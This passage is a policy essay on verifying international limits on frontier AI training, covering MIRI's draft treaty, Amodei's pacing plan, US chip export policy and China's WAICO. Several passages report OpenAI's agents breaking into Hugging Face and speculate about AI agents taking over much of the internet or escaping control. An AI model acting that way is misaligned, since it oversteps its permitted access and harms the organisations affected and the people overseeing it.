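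Inspectors inside the registered data centres would have to determine whether the chips were training models or only running existing ones, which would still be allowed. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so slow network cables would prevent training but still let people use existing models. Operators would also declare what they had run, and inspectors could rerun some of it to see whether the results matched. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would provide further evidence. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

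The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to such limits because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This is a good argument against relying on satellites, and it explains why Scher and colleagues want inspectors inside data centres. However, they would allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, where a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so.

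The remaining checks are meant to detect activity missing from the registers. Each country would use its own satellites and other intelligence methods and promise not to obstruct those of other members. Confidentiality agreements couldn't stop employees from reporting violations. Those who did report them would have legal protection, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. If credible evidence pointed to a secret site, members could demand a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

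This last procedure has a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would see the refusal and could draw useful conclusions from it, but its only remedies would be to retaliate or leave the agreement. The inspections would work much better against third countries than between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

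### Which methods are ready

Most of the manual methods for checking an agreement already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I treaty on nuclear arms. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues think states could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, though moving smaller clusters into them would take longer because new space might have to be built for them.

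Chips that can reliably report their own use are not ready. They would allow data centres to be monitored remotely, so countries could admit fewer foreign inspectors. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues cite these figures but count the two to five years from late 2025, because they knew of no significant progress by then. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips, which might take four years, or adapt old ones, which might take one or two years if states were already tracking them.

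Some plans depend on this technology from the start. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that chips report how much computation they perform directly to an international agency, which would set limits with the agreement of member states. His scheme would be less intrusive than resident inspectors, but states couldn't rely on it until the hardware was secure.

Checking what a finished model is being used for is harder still. Scher and colleagues left this mostly aside because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. If he is right, that assumption no longer holds, and inspectors would have to make sure that permitted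 models were not doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warned that checks on chip use might become impossible if governments waited too long.

### Why a fixed cap wears out

A limit on compute restrains ability only as long as the same compute produces roughly the same model. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the compute needed to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could then train it in three days instead of two years.

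Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own, or about two years of normal progress. A similar breakthrough could make the cap obsolete before anyone could change it.

One remedy is to keep lowering the cap, as Aguirre's agency could do. But as the cap falls, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until they would be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues think this might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but their main remedy is to restrict research.

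The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many scattered sites, and more advanced AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or diagnosing disease, would remain legal. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or permitted under supervision.

To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to follow, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group working on an entirely different approach might need only ordinary computers. A famous researcher could not easily disappear from public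 view unnoticed, but an unknown one could.

### Who would decide, and what would happen to non-members

The United States and China would run the agreement through the Executive Council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, and each could veto its decisions. They could admit other countries to the Council, but ordinary members would have no vote there. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who builds frontier AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

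China would also gain access to AI chips that the United States now restricts. Members could normally buy these chips from one another, so the United States would have to relax its export controls on them, though either country could still block sales of chip-making equipment. Taiwan, whose factories the scheme depends on, would declare itself bound by the agreement without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

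Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also stop them from renting chips abroad, sanction them, and spy on them for signs of a secret project. If all this failed, members could take "protective actions" to disrupt the project. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

The legal argument for those actions is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that superintelligence could arrive so suddenly that states would have to act first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. A country without a seat on the Council might also object to accepting the judgement of the two countries that created most of the danger.

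### Calls that leave the details open

The best-known call for a ban is a much shorter statement, signed in October 2025 by tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how much agreement would be enough or how anyone would check compliance. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to fill those gaps.

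The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for less. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, though CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as a call to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

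In a letter described by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, so that governments have these tools if they ever need them. This would prepare for verified limits, and a government could agree to it without accepting any limit now. The letter does not specify when a slowdown should begin or who would order it.

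OpenAI endorsed the letter and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman sounded more worried after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

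#### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei went further and said that the slowdown should begin. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
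- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which amounts to common testing with unusually good access. The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The New Indian Express reports that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

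Amodei wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and cites the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. He does not resolve how to measure the rate of self-improvement, which is the most difficult measurement. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but no instrument measures that rate. An evaluator inside a company could at least see how much of the research AI was doing, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept the word of the other's evaluator.

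Of the company heads who backed Amodei, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorses the plan. Altman's promise was more useful because outsiders can check it. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the companies have so far let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

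In November, Amodei (2026) called for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which makes the top level of his September plan look like a distant possibility at most.

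Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, wants governments to act without waiting for one another. In *Statement* (2026), he asks every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on self-improving AI. Countries would close their markets to companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. This would not need a treaty, but most countries have no frontier developer to license, so market access would again be their main leverage.

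### The case against

#### Lost benefits

A long halt would delay whatever good more capable AI might do. Amodei, who hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is too high. They would keep existing models in use and exempt safe applications, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

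That estimate is contested. A 2023 survey asked researchers at top AI conferences to assume that AI came to outperform people at everything. On that assumption, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, and the rest put it lower. People also disagree about how long a delay would need to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough, because no one knows how to make a superintelligent system share human aims. They also doubt that AI could solve this problem for us, since an early system might be too weak or too untrustworthy to help.

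#### Cheating

The draft would leave the data centres in place, so a country that openly broke the agreement could start a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more warning, perhaps a decade, because the violator would first have to rebuild its industry. Scher and colleagues considered this but judged the benefits of running today's models worth the risk. They are optimistic that inspectors and determined governments could stop a rogue state, though it is less clear who could stop the United States or China.

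#### State surveillance

Tracking researchers, banning publications and concentrating chips in monitored buildings would give governments new powers that they could abuse. In the United States, the research ban might also be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether blocking publication violated free speech.

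Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten freedom more than the surveillance would. They argue that if a private company built one and managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They would limit the new surveillance powers through narrow rules, transparency and supervision by several countries. This answer will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is decades away or impossible will see surveillance that begins immediately and prevents nothing.

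#### Advantage to incumbents

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder to overtake, whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

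Amodei answers that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. In passages that thezvi quotes, he asks for a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. He also says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would not choose these terms, but Anthropic could still afford strict audits more easily than a start-up could.

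MIRI has no product to protect, but its draft would also favour incumbents. Companies could keep selling models they had already trained, while newcomers couldn't legally train equally capable ones. However, the incumbents would lose their future models, on which much of their value to investors depends.

### What governments have said

No government appears to have taken up the MIRI draft. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, mentions that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked the institute for concrete proposals. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest that states begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

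Trump rejected Amodei's appeal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His view that "whoever wins AI wins" is hard to reconcile with a voluntary slowdown. His administration has been more receptive to outside evaluators, and Amodei says the White House's September accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to the first one he proposed.

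American voters may be more cautious about AI than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The question did not mention China or foreign inspectors, so the answers are weak evidence about support for a treaty.

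China's state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions made that response likely. He wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips and chip-making equipment. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also insists no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. The MIRI draft makes China a better offer by giving it chips and a veto in return for stopping, but MIRI is a nonprofit and can't provide either.

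## The United States: security and commercial reasons for its own programme

The US government could offer China chips and a veto, but it has rejected agreements much weaker than MIRI's. It leaves frontier AI development to competing private companies. Federal policy is to remove obstacles for these companies, help them sell abroad and keep China from getting their best technology.

### What the government has said

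Much of this policy dates from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In the foreword, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction, quoted in Asia Times, says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, although that race ended when someone reached the Moon, and a country that leads in AI can lose its lead the next year.

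The Plan accepts some international rules. Its full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies have too often proposed burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that clash with American values. It also alleges that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposes that American diplomats argue inside these bodies for rules that favour innovation. It also calls for common standards in one area, with other countries adopting American-style screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

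Seven months later the president's science adviser took a harder line. "We totally reject global governance of AI", said Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI policy should be local because people's needs differ from place to place. He said that centralised control in the name of safety could make AI a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He also worried that the world would abandon AI out of fear, as he thinks it did with nuclear power.

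Safety rules can protect established companies, though most established AI companies are American. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because many countries have run reactors under international inspection for decades, and inspection made suppliers more willing to sell to them.

The United States nevertheless signed the summit's Delhi Declaration. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, 91 other countries and organisations, including China, endorsed it. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, so it seems to decide case by case and to object mainly to giving an international body authority over its companies.

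Trump gave the UN General Assembly other reasons on 22 September 2026. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, and promised not to stifle a technology that might become bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In excerpts printed in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he says that the government will "only encourage" AI and watch it through the Department of Justice.

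The comparison with climate change shows Trump's opinion of the critics but provides no evidence about AI. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* also points out that many leading AI programmers and executives have given the same warnings. The Justice Department can prosecute someone after an AI system has broken the law, but prosecution would do little about the permanent harms that worry Bengio or Amodei.

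Trump's tone had changed more than his position by 19 November, when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", mainly on economic grounds, saying that Americans had invented the technology and that it was bringing prosperity to people everywhere. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly argued that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

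The United States does work with other governments to protect the technology. Four days before the speech, it signed a declaration with nine partners on sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories are not jointly developing AI or limiting what companies may build.

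### Military and cyber power

The Action Plan treats AI as a source of military strength and says the armed forces must adopt it "aggressively" to preserve US military preeminence. It recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency, and that the government build data centres for military and intelligence work that can withstand the most capable state attackers.

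Under these agreements, the armed forces would have a reserve of computing power in the data centres that companies fill with chips for commercial reasons. A cap on training would therefore limit what the armed forces could use later. In a joint project, other governments would hold the same models. The Plan also says that researchers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes AI hard to trust in defence. It proposes safety research to fix this, which serves to get AI into military use sooner.

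In cybersecurity, a model that is good at writing software can also find flaws in it, which attackers can exploit and defenders can fix. The Plan predicts that AI will become more useful to both. It also says that adversaries will probably soon have models with dangers similar to those in American ones.

The best security reason for keeping a lead seems to be that it gives defenders time. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, American banks and power companies have roughly that long to repair the flaws a new American model finds before a Chinese model can find them too. But the lead only helps defenders who have access to the model. When the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, it also kept those models from hospitals and banks in allied countries.

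Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins goes further, since it implies that second place is worthless. China has been second for years, yet it has a large army and a growing AI industry, and it takes part in international negotiations. The slogan makes sense only if a small lead could suddenly become overwhelming, for instance because AI systems started to improve their successors faster than a rival could follow. Amodei thinks this process has begun. If he is right, the last few months before a breakthrough could matter more than all the previous years, but developers would also be most likely to lose control of their systems during those months.

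### Why foreign inspectors would be unwelcome

Much of the Action Plan is hard to reconcile with letting foreign officials into American laboratories. Under the plan, the defence and intelligence agencies would help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees, and data centres would contain no technology from adversaries. A Chinese inspector with access to the servers, or even to records of what they had run, could learn secrets that China can now get only by stealing them. The companies also have reason to object, because an inspector might pass their trade secrets to a competitor.

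The government is much keener on checking other countries. The Plan tells the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. It also suggests using features built into advanced chips to confirm that the chips are not in "countries of concern", and calls for more monitoring of buyers in places where smugglers operate.

For now, the United States is developing tools to keep chips away from China. States would need many of the same tools to verify limits on training, but the United States has not offered China any way to check where American chips are or what they are being used for.

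### The "Manhattan Project" proposal and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and to give their supplies the highest priority in defence procurement.

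The companies would probably have done most of the work, rather than a secret government laboratory as the name suggests. The programme would have been purely national, and its purpose was to beat China. Its drawback was that announcing a crash programme to build such a powerful technology would have given China a strong reason to start one too.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by an order signed in November 2025, has a different purpose from that programme, though people sometimes confuse the two, partly because the order also invokes the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The mission covers fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology.

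The Genesis Mission has a similar aim to the model that CERN and Mistral are building for physicists, but it is far larger and controlled by one government. It does not aim to build AGI, and it neither nationalises the AI companies nor limits what they may train. Some of these companies supply it with technology. The companies are still racing to build more capable general-purpose models.

### What the companies stand to gain

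Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which he put at three times the cost of landing people on the Moon. That is several hundred times the value of the first phase of Europe's new joint laboratory. Investors are paying for this because they expect better models to bring in more money. A strict cap on training would leave many of the new data centres without the work they were built for, and a joint project that replaced private laboratories would take away the companies' main product. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, would have had to tell investors about such effects on its business.

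The weekend before his UN speech, Trump vowed not to allow the AI industry's "destruction", according to Gulf News, which calls AI a major driver of the US economy. If he is counting on that growth, he has a reason to oppose limits on AI apart from competition with China.

Foreign customers also matter a great deal. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. The Action Plan proposes selling other countries the "full stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards. It warns that countries that can't buy American technology will turn to China. *America's AI Action Plan*, the government's shorter summary, calls for an "enduring global alliance" built on this advantage.

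In New Delhi Kratsios announced several schemes to support these sales:

- financing for poorer countries, through American development and export agencies and a new World Bank fund
- a National Champions Initiative, to fit partner countries' own companies into the American system
- work on industry-led standards for AI agents
- a Tech Prosperity Corps, in which Peace Corps volunteers would help to put AI into public services

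His alternative to the shared laboratory that some middle powers want is for American companies to build data centres abroad that the buyers would own. "They build it; it's yours", he told the summit. A buyer could adapt American models to its own languages, but it would have no share in the next frontier model and no vote on how to develop it.

Two decisions since then have made the offer less attractive. The June order showed that Washington could cut foreigners off from a model at any time. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he meant this literally, companies could no longer build what Kratsios had offered.

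### Chip sales to China

Security and commercial interests conflict most openly over chip exports. The Action Plan says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of both strategic competition and national security. But Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, would earn more if it could sell to everyone.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control sales worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted certain allies but limited exports to many other countries. Nvidia replied that the rule did nothing for security and risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. In February 2026 Kratsios told his Indian audience that Trump had repealed the rule, and complained that it had put partners such as India in a second tier. The Trump administration had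 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

US policy on selling AI chips directly to China changed more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

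#### The H200 decision

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the terms for selling H200 chips to China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make the chips and send them to the United States, where officials would inspect them and collect a 25 per cent duty before sending them on to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

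Officials seem to have concluded that a complete ban was pushing Chinese companies, above all Huawei, to develop their own chips. If Chinese companies could buy good American chips, they would have less reason to invest in Chinese ones, and the United States would still keep the best chips for itself. The duty also gave the government a financial interest in sales it had previously banned on security grounds.

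The argument has two weaknesses. First, the H200 may be a generation old, but it can train modern frontier models, and China's main disadvantage is its shortage of computing power. Second, Beijing could accept the chips while protecting its own industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators considered requiring companies to show they were investing in Chinese chips before importing American ones. If companies had to buy both, the American sales would add to China's computing power without doing much to slow its chip makers.

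#### Treasury against Commerce

Chinese companies could also get round the controls on direct sales by renting chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips and served Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. US investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegation.

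The affair exposed a dispute inside Trump's cabinet. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confronted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room over Lutnick's inaction. On 13 November Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen", he said, as part of what Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) calls an unusually public rebuke. Commerce and the Justice Department answered that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024.

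Trump said he understood both sides. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). That would be a diplomatic reason for allowing sales, in addition to the commercial one.

Bessent also said that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). It is unclear whether this contradicts the H200 decision, because the H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory, which is very useful for running large models.

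#### The November rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the rental route. Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So Commerce was the rule's author in name only, and Bessent's side seems to have won.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. This limit applies across linked data centres. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

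At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 chips would need about 16 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI would cap training, and about seven weeks to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to train a capable model without crossing the limit. The limit does stop them from renting enough in one place to match what the leading American companies use, which is presumably its aim.

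The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Singapore had signed the American-led declaration on secure supply chains one day earlier.

The timing was also awkward for diplomacy because Trump left for China the same day to meet President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or announces technology measures before such meetings. If chip controls are partly a bargaining tool, China may expect to negotiate them away, and American companies can't be sure how long any rule will last. After the trip, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept it if none went. But he repeated the case for selling: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

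### Pressure for rules at home

Many Americans, including some in the government and the industry, want more control over AI than Trump's speeches would suggest.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. It also gives other governments no right to see the auditor's findings. Still, it commits the companies in principle to letting outsiders check their work, and an auditor with experience of checking these companies could help design a method that other countries might accept.

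Amodei wants a federal law that would do more than the accord. Kratsios also told the Delhi summit that the public would not trust AI without rules. But the national framework he described would protect children, copyright, workers and free speech, and he did not mention models that might escape control or help someone build a weapon.

Congress has concentrated on China, and none of the steps described here would restrict what an American company may train. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing power. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales, tracking chips after export, and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chip makers. Members of both parties have demanded answers about the Megaspeed affair. Two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, asked whether "political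 considerations" had improperly influenced policy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’*. Republican committee chairmen asked Huang to appear before them, and Lutnick reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the October poll. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unrestrained building of data centres, which many communities dislike for their noise and pollution. If enough towns blocked data centres, the American programme would slow, even though objecting to noise does not imply support for a treaty.

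Trump shifted his position on 20 November, one day after his speech in Shenzhen. He told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's report gives no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. According to KJZZ, Trump was facing growing technology outages in the United States when he made the announcement, and had already replaced the White House's cyber director following the outages.

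The two statements are compatible if "globalist" means rules that a large international body would write or enforce. In a deal between two leaders, Trump could refuse anything he disliked, and no third country would have a vote. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has similarly argued that the country must not fall behind but must be able to intervene if AI causes harm. Trump once called fear of AI a hoax. He now accepts that the two leading countries might need some rules in common, though the guardrails may come to nothing.

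### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Trump opposes AI rules largely on the grounds that if the United States held back, China would overtake it. How well the evidence supports this claim depends on who holds back and for how long.

If the United States alone stopped training frontier models indefinitely, China would almost certainly catch up. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, accept this.

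Most of the rules under discussion would delay developers far less. A month of independent testing before each release would shorten a lead of six to nine months by at most one month, and by less if the developer kept working on its next model during the tests. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the break-in at Hugging Face, yet the estimated American lead in late November was still six to seven months. This shows that one leading developer can pause some training for a while without losing the country's lead, but not what a nationwide slowdown would do, since OpenAI's American rivals kept going.

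The claim also leaves out what China gains from American speed. Kratsios said that when competitors announce breakthroughs, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in them. If Chinese developers do learn by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy and so slow them somewhat too. No one knows by how much, and some Chinese advances are original.

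Computing power probably protects America's AI lead better than rushing development does. A few months of testing would not change the country's large advantage in chips, but selling advanced chips to China might. The administration approved sales of the H200 to China, which would have been very hard to justify if it believed every month of the lead was precious. The approval suggests that it treats the lead as one interest to weigh against trade and good relations.

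The argument is weakest against restraint that both the United States and China accept, because neither would then gain a lead from the other's restraint. Washington could still object that China might cheat. That concern is serious, given the rewards for cheating and the weaknesses of inspection, but it is a reason to work on verification, not to reject every agreement in advance.

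## China: its proposed world organisation and its national programme

China's government is much friendlier to international rules on AI than the American government. It has voted for the UN's new bodies, published plans for global governance and founded an organisation with 38 member states. But like the American government, it has not offered foreign inspectors access to its data centres, and Chinese companies build frontier AI under a national programme.

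### From an initiative to an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023. It calls on countries to keep AI under human control, test it according to its risks and give developing countries a larger say. It also opposes exclusive groups and technology monopolies that hold other countries back, a position plainly aimed at American chip controls. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European office that monitors Chinese standards, identifies two principles as the basis for what came later: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

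China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own action plan. The plan's 13 points concern oversight and wider use of AI, including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and sharing information about risks. None of them would limit what a developer may train.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Chinese officials said it would complement the UN, which they called the "main channel" for AI governance (Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*). By June 2026, the government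 was stepping up its preparations for the organization (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

### What the organisation is for

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, although the UN has no authority over it.

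Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Its four purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address risks together. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
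- help countries to build AI capacity
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encourage scientific cooperation and joint work on open-source AI
- promote global governance in step with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

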